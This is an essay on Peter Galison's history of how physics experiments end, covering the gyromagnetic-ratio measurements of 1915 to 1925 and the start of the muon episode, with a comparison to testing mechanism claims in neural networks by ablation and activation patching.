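# How physicists decided that backgrounds were excluded and an experiment could end, and what would settle a claim about a neural network's mechanism

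## The question Galison asked about experiments

Peter Galison's *How Experiments End* (1987) is a history of how physicists decide that an effect is real and stop looking for other explanations of their readings, a decision that textbooks pass over. It covers three episodes between 1915 and 1974: the measurement of the gyromagnetic ratio, which relates the magnetism of a piece of iron to the rotation of the electrons inside it; the discovery of the muon, a particle in cosmic rays; and the discovery of weak neutral currents, a form of the weak nuclear force in which the interacting particles keep their electric charges. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a similar decision. They propose that particular internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and at some point they have to judge that they have tested the proposal enough.

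Galison took his doctorate at Harvard in physics and the history of science, and in his thesis (1983), also titled *How Experiments End*, he explained why he picked these cases. In each case, some physicists believed, for weeks or years, a result that physicists now reject. Each also let him compare two groups who worked on the same problem with different equipment or expectations, which makes it easier to see what each group took to be good evidence. The errors matter most. If later work confirms a result, the experiment seems to have ended without a decision, because the effect was there and the experimenters saw it. A wrong result can't be explained that way, so one has to ask what the experimenters thought was sufficient.

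Galison's three cases are famous and were picked because something went wrong in them, so they cannot show how often experiments end on a wrong result. They are also unusual because they settled something people wanted to know. Hacking (1990), a philosopher of science who reviewed Galison's book, remarked that most experiments that do not end in disarray end with the workers getting enough out of them to continue their careers.

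Published papers are a poor guide to such decisions because physicists tidy the story before publishing. Hendry (1989), in another review, noted that a result is often more convincing to its readers than to the person who obtained it, since the trials and false starts never reach print. So Galison's *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* draws on internal memoranda, minutes of meetings, log books, computer simulations and grant applications, and on interviews in the United States, France, England and Switzerland. He had little choice, since physicists of the 1970s no longer wrote one another the long scientific letters on which historians of Einstein and Bohr rely. Collins (1989), a sociologist of science, was concerned that everyone Galison interviewed seems to have been a principal actor, so the reader never really hears from a physicist who stayed unpersuaded. That is a fair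 complaint, though it matters less for explaining what convinced the experimenters than for explaining what convinced everybody else.

### Why the search has no natural end

A reading shows that something happened to an instrument, but an experimenter wants to make a claim about the cause, and other causes could have produced the same reading. The obvious approach is to list those other causes and exclude them one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives an example of this "Sherlock Holmes strategy". Scientists who claimed to have observed electric discharges in the rings of Saturn argued that their signals could not have come from defects in the telemetry, interaction with Saturn's environment, lightning or dust, which left discharges in the rings as the only explanation.

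The argument is that the signals came from the rings, the telemetry, the environment, lightning, or dust, that they did not come from the last four, and that they therefore came from the rings. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on those five being the only possibilities, and excluding four of them does not establish that. Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 recorded the same thing, which is a strong argument against a fault in one of them but not against a sixth cause at Saturn that would have acted on both.

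In the thesis, Galison argues that every experimental result carries the proviso "all other things being equal", and that nobody could check, even in principle, "the infinite set of possible interfering effects". Physicists must therefore decide when to stop on grounds other than logic.

One could reply that experimenters do not need certainty and only have to make the alternatives improbable. As a description of what physicists do this is right, but it moves the difficulty without removing it. To say how improbable the unlisted causes are, one must already have a view of how well one understands the apparatus, and that view comes from past experience and from theory more than from the readings in hand. Galison's own formula is that an experiment ends when the result will "stand up in court", which Bloor (1991), a sociologist of knowledge, glosses as the point at which scientists have answered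 all the objections they can think up. Nobody can answer an objection that nobody has thought of, so a result can stand up in court and still be false. (Whether the courtroom picture leaves the physical world enough of a say is what Galison and his critics went on to argue about.)

### Signal, background and two kinds of error

A Geiger counter clicks when radiation passes through it. If one beside a rock clicks 50 times a minute, some of the clicks come from the rock. These are the signal, the part of a reading that the sought effect produces. Others come from cosmic rays and the faint radioactivity of the walls. These are background, which is anything other than the sought effect that produces the same reading. The clicks all sound alike, so listening can't separate them. If you take the rock away and count 20 clicks a minute, the signal seems to be 30. But subtracting the 20 removes only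 the background that stayed behind when you took the rock away. If the rock sat on a dish with radioactive dust on it, and you took the dish away too, some of the 30 clicks came from the dust.

Hendry reads the book as mainly about separating an effect from its background, which can be done in many ways, including calculation, filtering and compensation. Someone using a radiation counter could calculate how many cosmic rays to expect, stack lead bricks around the apparatus to block some of the radiation, or run a second counter in the next room and subtract its count. Each method relies on an assumption. Subtraction, for instance, assumes that the second counter is as sensitive as the first. Accelerator experiments pose the same problem. In the neutral-current experiments, as Bloor puts it, physicists had to distinguish real signals, which were events set off by neutrinos, from noise, which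 was events set off by neutrons.

Error is a different matter from background, although the two can meet. Suppose someone weighs a 100-gram brass weight ten times on a balance whose zero has slipped by three grams. The readings, in grams, are

103.1, 102.9, 103.0, 103.0, 103.2, 102.8, 103.1, 102.9, 103.0, 103.0.

The ten readings have a mean of 103.0 grams and a standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, of about 0.12 grams. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of ten gives about 0.04, the usual estimate of how far chance may have shifted the mean. The estimate is therefore 103.0 grams, give or take 0.04, but the true value is three grams away, about eighty times that margin. A thousand readings would shrink the margin to about 0.004 grams without reducing the three-gram error.

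The small differences between the readings are random error, which varies from one reading to the next and shows up as scatter. The three grams are systematic error, which shifts all the readings the same way and need not add any scatter. The formal definition of random error helps explain why systematic error is so much harder to estimate. Beamex's *Random error*, a dictionary entry that follows the international vocabulary of metrology, defines random error as the result of a single measurement minus the mean of a large number of measurements of the same value. The definition doesn't include the true value, so an experimenter can estimate random error from the readings alone. To estimate systematic error, she needs something besides the readings, such as a weight she already trusts or a balance that works on another principle. An overlooked background can also shift all the readings the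 same way. A counter owner who forgets about the walls will read 20 clicks too high every minute.

Professionals fall into this too. Franklin (1988), a physicist and philosopher of science, gives the example of measurements of a number that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter in the decay of the neutral kaon. The world average of the measurements before 1973 differs from the average after it by eight standard deviations. If the errors were purely random and normally distributed, a gap that wide would occur about once in 800 trillion comparisons, so some of the experimenters must have overlooked a systematic effect. Presumably they had looked for such effects and at some point stopped. Franklin thinks it reasonable to stop when a result agrees with previous measurements or existing theory. That may be a reasonable rule of thumb, but if the earlier measurements share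 the error, or the theory is wrong, agreement will end the search when it should continue. This happened to Einstein and his collaborator W. J. de Haas when they measured the gyromagnetic ratio.

### Three things that "the end" can mean

An experiment can be said to end when an experimenter becomes convinced of the result, when the group publishes it, or when a community of physicists accepts it and builds on it. These events can be years apart, and much of the disagreement about Galison's book comes from confusing them.

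What convinces a physicist is personal and depends on familiarity with the apparatus. Someone who has built a detector and fixed its faults knows how it tends to fail, and even close colleagues may need different evidence before they believe a result. Some physicists trust a single very clear photograph of a particle's track, while others dismiss it, arguing that anything can happen once. Familiarity can also lead to doubt. Einstein reportedly joked in 1922 that nobody believes a theory except its author, while everybody believes an experiment except the physicist who conducted it.

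A published paper has to persuade people who have never seen the apparatus, and the evidence it presents can differ from the evidence that persuaded the experimenters. In the thesis, Galison reports that two leading members of the American neutral-current team found a handful of especially clear events persuasive, and that the team never cited those events in print as part of its case. The team published once the more statistical analyses were ready. Readers of the paper could learn why the group thought outsiders should believe in neutral currents, but not what had persuaded those two members.

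Franklin thinks the judgement that matters is acceptance by the community, and his one "minor quibble" is that Galison concentrated on arguments inside the groups and gave too little room to published ones. The quibble seems sound, since Galison's evidence is richer on how experimenters came to be convinced than on how everyone else did. Acceptance is not final either. Hendry stresses that the process has no absolute ending, because new evidence or a new theory can reveal a possibility that everyone had left out. In 1915, for example, the wrong gyromagnetic ratio got past its discoverers and into print. An American physicist soon confirmed it, and the physicists working on the problem took several years to become convinced that it was wrong.

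### Claims about the inside of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. A language model, which is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and applies simple fixed functions. The multipliers are called weights. Training sets them through a very large number of small adjustments that improve the predictions, and they don't change afterwards. The numbers that flow through the layers are called activations, and they change with every input. No engineer decides what an individual weight is for, so a network can do a task well even though the people who trained it can't explain how.

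Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. For each position in the text, a head gives that position and every earlier one a share between 0 and 1, with the shares adding up to 1, and collects information from those positions in those proportions. The head's output at position *i* is the sum over *j* of *a<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*, where *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the share given to position *j* and *v<sub>j</sub>* is a list of numbers the head computes from whatever the network holds at position *j*. Roughly, a head moves information from earlier words to later ones.

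A mechanism claim is a statement of how particular internal parts of a network produce a behaviour. For example, if a model continues the words "The capital of France is" with "Paris", someone might claim that one attention head moves information from "France" to the last word, and that later layers need this information to name the city. A group of components that, on the investigator's account, carries out a given task is called a circuit.

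The list of possible explanations for a neural network's behavior remains open, even though investigators avoid some of the physicist's difficulties. They can read every weight, and no outside signals contaminate their measurements. Running the same input twice gives the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is almost no random error, though results do scatter when investigators vary the wording of the input. But a small model with 144 attention heads has 2<sup>144</sup> possible subsets of heads, about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>, and there are many possible explanations of what the heads in any one subset do. Investigators choose among these explanations by intervening on the network, and an intervention can change the output for reasons unrelated to the explanation being tested.

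Ablation is the bluntest intervention. The investigator replaces a component's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input, and checks whether the network can still do the task. For example, a toy network should answer yes when a number *x* is positive. One of its components outputs *h* = 4 whatever the input, and the final step answers yes when *x* + *h* is greater than 4, so the network is always right. If *h* is set to zero, the network answers yes only when *x* is above 4, and gets every positive number up to 4 wrong. It fails because the final step relies on a constant that is now missing. The component can't be detecting positive numbers, since its output never varies, but an investigator who saw only these errors might well conclude that it does. If *h* is instead replaced with its average, which is also 4, the network works as before. Averages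 can mislead too, because a component that only ever outputs +1 or −1 may average to 0, a value that the later layers have never received.

In these terms, the reading is the drop in performance, the signal is the part of the drop caused by losing the proposed function, and the background is the damage that any disturbance of the same size in the same place would have done. The ablation did break the network, much as the balance did show 103 grams. Repeating the ablation on ten thousand more numbers would give the same misleading result with greater precision.

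In activation patching, the investigator runs the network on one input and records an internal value, then runs it on a second input with the recorded value in place of the one the network would have computed, and checks whether the output moves towards the answer for the first input. If inserting a head's output from "The capital of France is" while the model processes "The capital of Poland is" changes the answer from "Warsaw" to "Paris", something in that head's output made the difference. This test is more delicate than knocking the head out, and much better, because general damage would be unlikely to produce "Paris" in particular.

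Physicists rely on interventions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hacking's argument about microscopes, in which an observer injects fluid into a cell, expecting it to change shape. If it does, the observer has more reason to trust both the microscope and the observation. According to the same entry, no strategy of this kind, and no fixed combination of them, guarantees a correct result. The more rival accounts predict the same outcome, the less the test supports any one of them. There are several such accounts for the head and the two capitals. For example, the head may carry the name of the country, which a later layer turns into a city, or it may already carry the name of the city. Either would turn "Warsaw" into "Paris".

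To separate these two possibilities, an investigator can insert the head's output on the French sentence into "The currency of Poland is". If the head carries the country, the answer should change from "zloty" to "euro". If it carries only the city, one might expect the answer to stay the same. A change would be decent evidence for the country, until a colleague suggests that the head does carry "Paris" and a later layer infers France from it.

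## The gyromagnetic ratio: a wrong value confirmed, 1915 to 1925

In 1820, a few weeks after Hans Christian Oersted showed that an electric current moves a compass needle, André-Marie Ampère proposed that all magnetism comes from currents. He later placed a magnet's currents in its molecules, but for almost a century nobody could show that they existed. In 1861 James Clerk Maxwell built an apparatus that spun an electromagnet, which should have tilted like a gyroscope if the current inside it carried momentum. He saw no tilt, but he did not know what a current consisted of, so he could not calculate how large a tilt to expect. De Haas and his wife, Geertruida de Haas-Lorentz, calculated in 1915 that it would have been about 0.00013 radians, which Maxwell had little chance of seeing.

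### The predicted value

The discovery of the electron made it possible to put a number on Ampère's idea. Suppose an electron of mass *m* and charge *e* circles at angular velocity ω in an orbit of radius *r*. Its angular momentum is

*L* = *m*ω*r*².

The electron passes each point of the orbit ω/2π times a second, which amounts to a current of *e*ω/2π around an area of π*r*². The magnetic moment, which measures how strong a magnet the orbit is, equals the current times the area:

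*M* = *e*ω*r*²/2.

Dividing the angular momentum by the magnetic moment gives

*L*/*M* = 2*m*/*e*.

The radius and the speed cancel, so the ratio is the same for every orbiting electron, and for any piece of iron whose magnetism comes from such electrons. Owen Richardson, then at Princeton, published this calculation in 1908. With the values of *e* and *m* that physicists used in 1915, the ratio is 1.13 × 10⁻⁷ grams per electromagnetic unit of charge.

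Later physicists found it convenient to write the ratio as

*L*/*M* = (2*m*/*e*)(1/*g*),

where *g*, the g-factor, is 1 for an orbiting electron. A larger *g* means less rotation for the same amount of magnetism, so at *g* = 2 the iron carries half the angular momentum that the orbital theory predicts. Other arrangements of charge have other values. A ball with its mass spread evenly inside it and its charge on the surface has a *g* of 5/3 when it spins, according to classical physics. The experimenters mostly reported *L*/*M* itself, or the value of *e*/*m* that they inferred from it, but Galison (1982), in *Theoretical Predispositions in Experimental Physics*, restates all their results as values of *g*, which makes them easy to compare.

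### An iron cylinder on a fibre

A person on a swivel chair who turns over a spinning wheel will start to rotate, because the total angular momentum has to stay the same. Magnetising an iron bar should make it rotate for the same reason. The electrons' orbits, which had pointed in all directions and cancelled out, line up along the bar, so the bar has to turn the other way. Richardson hung up an iron bar, magnetised it suddenly and saw no rotation. He blamed unspecified "disturbing effects".

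Einstein came to the problem in 1914 through a patent dispute about gyrocompasses, in which he was the expert witness. He worked with de Haas at the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, the German national physics laboratory in Berlin, and neither knew of Richardson's attempt. Einstein cared about the result because if electrons kept circling at absolute zero, when molecular motion stops, they might be an example of zero-point energy, a disputed idea that he and Otto Stern had argued for in 1913. Paul Ehrenfest had since shown that part of their argument did not work. On 12 February 1915, a week before he first lectured on the results, Einstein wrote to his friend Michele Besso that the experiment would soon be finished and would have proved that a zero-point energy exists.

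Einstein and de Haas hung an iron cylinder from a thin fibre inside a coil. An alternating current in the coil kept reversing the cylinder's magnetism, and each reversal should have given the cylinder a tiny twist. Richardson had looked for a single twist. Einstein and de Haas matched the current's frequency to the rate at which the cylinder naturally twisted back and forth, so that the twists built up, as small pushes do on a swing. Mirrors on the cylinder reflected a beam of light on to a scale 145 centimetres away, where the spot moved by millimetres.

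To calculate *L*/*M* from the movement of the spot, they also needed the cylinder's magnetisation and its damping, the friction that limits the swing. At resonance, the size of the swing is proportional to *L*/*M* times the magnetisation, divided by the damping, so an error in the magnetisation or the damping directly affects the value of *L*/*M*.

The usual way to find the damping is to let the cylinder swing freely and watch the swings die away, but these were too small for that. Instead, Einstein and de Haas changed the frequency of the current and measured how quickly the swing shrank as it moved away from resonance. Let *b* be the size of the swing as a fraction of its maximum, and *v* twice the gap between the driving frequency and the resonant one. The damping, divided by the cylinder's moment of inertia, is then

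*vb*/√(1 − *b*²).

At one point on their curve *v* was 0.152 and *b* was 0.649, which gives a damping of 0.130. They repeated this for seven deflections, from 15 millimetres down to 3, and each should have given the same damping. The seven values, which Galison reproduces, were 0.120, 0.130, 0.124, 0.121, 0.114, 0.108 and 0.096.

Einstein and de Haas kept the four values from the larger deflections, which average 0.124, and dropped the other three because they thought the smaller deflections were too hard to measure accurately. Their result for *L*/*M* was 1.11 × 10⁻⁷, or *g* = 1.02, with an uncertainty of about 10 percent. The predicted value of *L*/*M* was 1.13 × 10⁻⁷. They acknowledged that such close agreement might be an accident.

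The omission of the dropped points does not explain the error. With all seven points, *g* would have come out about 5 percent higher by Galison's reckoning, and even the smallest of the seven values, used alone, would have raised it only to about 1.3. The dropped points still look suspicious, because the values fall steadily as the deflections get smaller. Einstein called the results for small deflections systematically wrong in a letter to de Haas-Lorentz.

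The magnetisation was a weaker point. Einstein and de Haas took it from curves for standard iron rather than measuring it on their own cylinder, and they also calculated the coil's field instead of measuring it. *Proof of Ampere's Currents* (Einstein and De Haas, 1915) gives the saturation magnetisation of iron, the most it can reach, as 1200 in one place and 1300 in another, and an earlier version gives 1100 and 1260. Wolfram's *Einstein-de Haas Effect*, a modern demonstration of the experiment, gives 1707. If their cylinder had reached 1707, the same deflections would have implied a *g* between 1.3 and 1.4. The cylinder may well have fallen short of saturation in a weak field, so this doesn't establish why their result was wrong. But a different value for one borrowed number could shift the answer this much without adding any scatter to the readings.

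### Disturbances larger than the effect

The earth's magnetic field was the main source of background. Galison estimates the torque, or turning force, of the effect itself at about 0.005 erg. If the cylinder is 1 percent out of line with the coil, the earth's field pulls on the sideways part of the cylinder's magnetism with a torque of about 10 erg, 2,000 times the effect. The earth's field also magnetises the iron sideways. If 1 percent of the coil's field points sideways too, that sideways part exerts a torque of about 1,000 erg on this magnetism, 200,000 times the effect. These estimates are rough, and the last is probably too high because a thin rod is hard to magnetise crosswise, but even a ten-thousandth of it would be twenty times the effect. Both disturbances alternate at the same frequency as the current, so the resonance amplifies them along with the signal.

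Einstein and de Haas surrounded the apparatus with coils wound on hoops a metre in radius and adjusted the current to cancel the earth's field. They checked the cancellation by turning the fibre to different angles and measuring the swing at each. Any remaining field would pull differently on the cylinder as its angle changed, so they took the field to be cancelled once the swing no longer depended on the angle. They tested for eddy currents, which a changing magnetic field sets up in any metal, by replacing the cylinder with a conductor of the same size that could not be magnetised. They also considered crystals in the iron that might stay magnetised sideways. According to the Einstein Papers Project's editorial note *Ampère's Molecular Currents*, they claimed to have eliminated every disturbance on their list or shown it to be negligible.

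The hoops proved too crude. After de Haas returned to the Netherlands in April 1915, he wound the coil directly on to the iron to keep the two aligned. He cancelled the earth's field with one large magnet near the middle of the bar and two small ones near its ends, and used an extra coil to cancel what remained. He also replaced the alternating current with short pulses, which a pendulum switched on at each half swing. His result was *g* = 1.2. Alfonso San Miguel and Bernard Pallandre reported in Europhysics News in 2024 that they had found one of these wire-wound bars, 23 centimetres long, in the storage of the Ampère Museum near Lyon, which had not inventoried it.

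Einstein, working separately, discharged a capacitor through the coil for about a thousandth of a second. The pulse reversed the iron's retained magnetism, and the field disappeared before it could push the cylinder about. He published the method in 1916 as a lecture demonstration, without giving a value for *g*.

John Quincy Stewart at Princeton went further in 1918. He removed the magnetism instead of reversing it. Removal takes a much weaker field and so causes much less interference. His samples were long thin wires, which hold their magnetism better than a short cylinder does. He placed six square coils around them, arranged like the faces of a cube, to cancel the earth's field in every direction.

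Stewart's check on the cancellation was also better. A sideways field pulls on a magnetised wire a little like it pulls on a compass needle, which changes how fast the wire swings on its fibre. So Stewart timed the wire unmagnetised, magnetised it, and adjusted the coils until the wire swung at its original rate. He then confirmed that wires magnetised upwards and downwards gave equal and opposite deflections when he removed the magnetism. His result was 2.0.

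### Barnett's converse experiment

If magnetising iron makes it turn, turning iron should magnetise it. Samuel Barnett, an American physicist, had been looking for this effect since 1909 because he wondered whether the earth's rotation might explain its magnetism. The expected field is 2π*L*/*M* for each revolution per second, or 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ gauss if *g* = 1. A rod turning a hundred times a second would produce less than a ten-thousandth of a gauss, while the earth's field is about half a gauss.

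In 1915 Barnett spun a steel rod beside an identical rod that stayed still. He wound the coils around the two rods in opposite directions, so that the effects of stray fields from the motor and elsewhere cancelled out. He found less than half the expected field, which corresponds to *g* = 2.3 instead of 1. This did not trouble him, because *g* would be larger than 1 if positive charges in the iron also circulated, in the opposite direction to the electrons. He was more interested in the earth's magnetic field, and the effect could account for less than one ten-billionth of it.

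Barnett repeated the work with a magnetometer, which measures a field directly. It was more sensitive than his earlier instrument but easier to disturb. His results for steel, cobalt and nickel, published in 1917, ranged from 1.1 to 1.4.

The table gives the values in the main text of Galison's 1982 paper, and the last column shows where his own summary table differs slightly. A later passage in the paper dates the value 1.929 to 1925, but the main text and the summary table both date it to 1931.

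| Published | Experimenters | What they did | *g* | *g* in the summary table, if different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | Einstein and de Haas | Drove an iron cylinder at resonance | 1.02 ± 0.10 (an earlier 1.4 set aside) | 1.45 for the value set aside |
| 1915 | Barnett | Spun a steel rod | 2.3 (2.0 from 1914 data, calculated in 1917) | 1.9 for the 1914 data |
| 1916 | De Haas | Wound the coil on the iron, used current pulses | 1.2 | |
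| 1917 | Barnett | Spun steel, cobalt and nickel, with a magnetometer | 1.4 to 1.1 | 1.39 to 1.09 |
| 1918 | Stewart | Demagnetised thin wires | 2.0 ± 0.2 | 1.96 ± 0.15 |
| 1919 | Beck | Resonance, with measured field and magnetisation | 1.8 | 1.88 |
| 1920 | Arvidsson | Resonance | 2.12 | |
| 1921 | De Haas | Repeated his experiment twice | 1.55 (March), 1.11 (July) | 1.54 and 1.08 |
| 1922 | Chattock and Bates | Modified Stewart's method | 1.97 | |
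| 1923 | Sucksmith and Bates | Improved on Chattock and Bates | 1.99 ± 0.024 | |
| 1925 | Barnett and Barnett | Spun rods, 159 sets of observations | 1.89, accurate to 2% | 1.89 ± 0.04 |

### Why the search stopped at 1

By the autumn of 1915, two published values of the gyromagnetic ratio differed by more than a factor of two. Einstein and de Haas then wrote a short note acknowledging Barnett's work. They said that the two experiments complemented each other "in a most satisfactory manner" but, as the Einstein Papers Project points out, did not mention the discrepancy.

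Einstein and de Haas had a defensible reason for setting aside their first result. Their calculation assumed that the magnetism reversed almost instantly, but it did not do so in the first set of measurements, which gave 1.4. They repeated the experiment, got 1.02 and published. The second result also had many weaknesses, but they did not examine those as closely. Frenkel (1979), in *On the history of the Einstein-de Haas effect*, concludes that they evidently considered the work complete once their value came close to the expected one. De Haas largely agreed. At the 1921 Solvay Congress, a small meeting of leading physicists in Brussels, he recalled that 1.02 was almost the classical value, "which led us to believe that experimental errors" had made the other too large. He also acknowledged that they had done the 1915 work very quickly, used irregularly wound coils, and calculated the field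 and estimated the magnetisation rather than measuring them.

The way the experimenters described their work made it easier to stop. Galison notes that de Haas, Barnett and others wrote *L*/*M*, which they measured, and 2*m*/*e*, which the theory predicted, as if they were interchangeable. De Haas thought in 1916 that his method might lead to an accurate determination of *e*/*m*. Anyone who treated the two quantities as the same would see a *g* of 1.2 as a 20 percent error, since other experiments had already fixed *e*/*m* quite well. In private, de Haas was less sure. He seems to have told Einstein that the discrepancy might be real, and Einstein replied that he could believe it, and that it would then be "very significant". Neither published this doubt.

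Barnett's case is more striking because he started closer to the right answer and moved away from it. In 1915 he published a value of 2.3 and explained it. By 1917 Einstein's result was out, and Barnett concluded that his new values, though all above 1, confirmed *g* = 1 "both qualitatively and quantitatively". He attached no importance to the differences because the experiment was so difficult. The low values probably came from his equipment, since he had changed instruments at the same time and later found that eddy currents had disturbed the magnetometer. He probably did not question them because they seemed to fit Einstein's theory.

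According to Frenkel, the Russian physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, in a 1916 review, and Richardson, in a book published the same year, also favoured Einstein's number over Barnett's. San Miguel and Pallandre suggest that reluctance to challenge a man of Einstein's standing may have delayed acceptance of the value 2. That is possible, but in 1915 the only available theory also predicted Einstein's number, so it is hard to tell how much his standing mattered.

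### Old data in new papers

When expectations changed, experimenters also changed their accounts of what they had already measured. Barnett had set aside his 1914 data because he had not cancelled the earth's field well enough, and his 1915 paper gave no value of *g* from them. The introduction to his 1917 paper gave *g* = 2.0 from those data, without mentioning the 2.3 he had published. Galison thinks Barnett did this because the 1914 measurements established that he had measured the effect before Einstein and de Haas, and because 2.0 was closer than 2.3 to 1, the value he now believed in.

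By 1922 Barnett believed the value was 2, and he emphasized the 2.3 and the 2.0. He described the 1917 results as means "intermediate between the values previously obtained" for steel and twice those values, so a reader would have had to work out that they lay somewhere between 1 and 2.

De Haas did something similar at the Solvay Congress, presenting the 1.4 and the 1.02 side by side, although the 1915 paper had explicitly rejected the experiment behind the 1.4 and had not even calculated a *g* from it. Galison thinks this reflected a growing suspicion that the people finding 2 might be right. If so, the suspicion did not last. De Haas's later measurements gave 1.55 and then 1.11, and he called the exact value an open question.

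Barnett and de Haas did not invent any of these numbers, but the rule for deciding which measurements counted had changed with the expected answer. A reader of only the later papers would have thought the early evidence favored 2 more clearly than it did.

### Scatter or a hidden shift

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had already offered an explanation of how theory influences measurement in a 1961 essay. Experiments that test a new theory often work at the limit of what instruments can do, so the readings scatter widely enough to fit more than one theory. Experimenters then pick out the agreement they expect. Fisher's *Kuhn and Measurement* quotes Kuhn's remark that scientists often cannot get numbers that fit a theory "until they know what numbers they should be making nature yield".

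Kuhn's example was the speed of sound. Finn recounts in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* that for more than a century the theoretical speed differed from the measured one by almost 20 percent. Laplace attributed the gap to the heat that a sound wave produces when it compresses air. Using the specific heats measured by François Delaroche and Jacques-Étienne Bérard, he predicted a speed within 2.5 percent of the measured one. Their specific heat result now seems to be wrong by more than 40 percent. Kuhn inferred that such measurements could have fitted other theories as well, and that the measurer's predisposition had been decisive.

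Galison argues that this does not fit the gyromagnetic experiments, and the published values support him. Einstein and de Haas gave an uncertainty of 0.10, and their result differs from a *g* of 2 by almost ten times that amount. Barnett's values of 1917 ran from 1.1 to 1.4, which also excludes 2. If scatter had been the problem, the readings should have been spread widely enough to allow either answer, but in both cases they clustered well away from the correct value.

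Galison's own explanation is that the errors were systematic, so the scatter of the readings did not reveal them, and that the theory predicted a definite value. An experimenter who keeps correcting a delicate apparatus must at some point decide that no systematic errors remain, and a match with the prediction is a natural point to do so. If each correction moves the result by a few tenths and the experimenter stops as soon as it is within 10 percent of 1, the result may eventually land there by accident, without anyone misreading a scale, and the published readings will look consistent.

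Galison's account seems to fit the experimenters better than Kuhn's, though not necessarily everyone else. In 1916 Kapitsa and Richardson were choosing between widely spread values from different laboratories, and they decided in favour of the theory, much as Kuhn describes. Kuhn's own example is not obviously about scatter, either. According to *Delaroche and Bérard and experimental error* (1990), physicists accepted Delaroche and Bérard's results as the most accurate available, and they stayed influential for forty years. A 40 percent error in such trusted measurements looks more like an undetected systematic error than random scatter.

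Experimenters could not simply have ignored theory. Maxwell had no prediction, and he treated his failure to find any effect of the electricity's inertia as probably significant. A prediction of 0.00013 radians would have shown him that his apparatus proved nothing either way. Galison calls this a dilemma for experimenters, who may need a prediction to distinguish an effect from disturbances but may stop too soon if they have one. He also conjectured that other famous errors by a factor of two, such as the one in the bending of starlight by the sun, had the same origin.

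### What reopened the question

Emil Beck in Zurich firmly expected *g* = 1. He set out to repeat Einstein and de Haas's experiment more precisely and thought the method would be well suited to measuring *e*/*m* exactly. His main improvements were in measuring quantities that they had estimated. He measured the coil's field with a tiny galvanometer, and the magnetisation on the cylinder itself. He tracked small differences in frequency with a purpose-built device, whereas they had interpolated between the steps of a meter. He also recorded the swings on photographic plates, which gave him a second, independent measurement of the damping.

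Beck got 1.8. He rechecked "all causes of error" and every change he had made to the original procedure, and the discrepancy remained. So a definite prediction and a strong belief in it are not enough to produce the predicted number. They produced it in 1915 partly because so many of the quantities in the calculation were uncertain, and Beck had removed most of that uncertainty.

Gustaf Arvidsson in Uppsala also described his work as a measurement of *m*/*e*. He had not seen Beck's or Stewart's results when he obtained 2.12, and it worried him. He wrote that physicists would have to understand magnetisation in oscillating fields better before they could draw precise conclusions. Three people had now arrived at a value near 2 independently, and Stewart had used a different method from the other two. (Agreement of this kind, across changes of apparatus, is part of what Galison later called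 stability.)

Einstein took the news well. After visiting Beck, he told de Haas in September 1919 that "a really good experimentalist" had repeated their measurements and found only half the expected effect. He had already asked for new experiments, and in March 1922 he was still urging the Reichsanstalt to settle the number. In December, while preparing for the Solvay Congress, de Haas (1920) sent Einstein a list of the recent experiments, most of which disagreed with theirs. Richardson, whose calculation had started this work, accepted the lower value in 1923. He observed in *The magnitude of the gyromagnetic ratio* that as experimenters improved their methods, their values tended to settle at *m*/*e*, half the value he had once thought most likely.

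Barnett's conversion took the most work. In October 1920 he reported that copper samples, which should have shown nothing in the magnetometer, had revealed eddy currents. He then spent years on the apparatus, and by 1922 it was taking up more than a seventh of the instrument makers' time at the Carnegie Institution's laboratory in Washington. His superiors lost patience, and he took his equipment to California. The paper he and his wife, L. J. H. Barnett, published there in 1925 has separate sections on air currents, heat from friction in the bearings, axial movement of the rotor, and small differences between clockwise and anticlockwise speeds. The other errors he identified included the effect of trolleys passing outside.

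The Barnetts' 1925 result, 1.89 ± 0.04, is reassuring, unlike the earlier ones, because most people by then expected 2 and the Barnetts reported a value that differed from it by more than their margin of error. G. G. Scott's later measurement at the General Motors research laboratories supported them, giving 1.919, which lies within that margin. In *Magnetomechanical Determination of Gyromagnetic Ratios* (1962), Scott describes a laboratory where he could hold stray fields below 10⁻⁵ oersted, and he still calls both kinds of experiment difficult.

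The explanation for a *g* near 2 came after the measurements. Stewart had proposed that the nucleus rotates in the opposite direction to the electrons, and Beck that there might be a new type of electron. Barnett had proposed that the electron might be a sphere spinning on its axis with its charge on the surface, for which an older theory of Max Abraham's gave exactly 2. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit introduced electron spin, an angular momentum that the electron has apart from its motion around the nucleus. For spin, *g* is 2. Iron's magnetism comes almost entirely from spin, but the electrons' orbits contribute a little, which is why the measured value falls slightly below 2.

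This changed the interpretation of the 1915 experiment. Magnetising iron does make it turn, but the orbiting electrons that Einstein and de Haas believed they had confirmed cause only a minor part of the turning. Frenkel observes that their experiment cannot formally count as a proof of Ampère's molecular currents. He also found that some textbooks of the 1970s credited Einstein and de Haas with measuring the anomalous value, near 2.

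## The muon: cosmic-ray particles that could not be electrons

In the gyromagnetic experiments, physicists kept accepting a wrong measurement partly because of a wrong prediction. Between 1934 and 1936, physicists who compared good cosmic-ray measurements with a correct theory concluded that the theory had failed, because they assumed that nearly all the charged particles in their apparatus were electrons. Galison puts the share of muons among the charged cosmic-ray particles at sea level at about 90 percent. The muon has the same charge as the electron and 207 times its mass, and physicists had been recording it for years without knowing that it existed.

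### Millikan's photons

Cosmic rays are high-energy radiation that reaches the earth from space. They knock electrons out of the atoms in air, so a charged electroscope slowly loses its charge even with nothing radioactive nearby. Robert Millikan, who ran the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and had won a Nobel Prize partly for measuring the electron's charge, believed the rays were photons, the particles of light. He thought hydrogen atoms throughout space were fusing into heavier atoms, each giving off a photon as its "birth cry".

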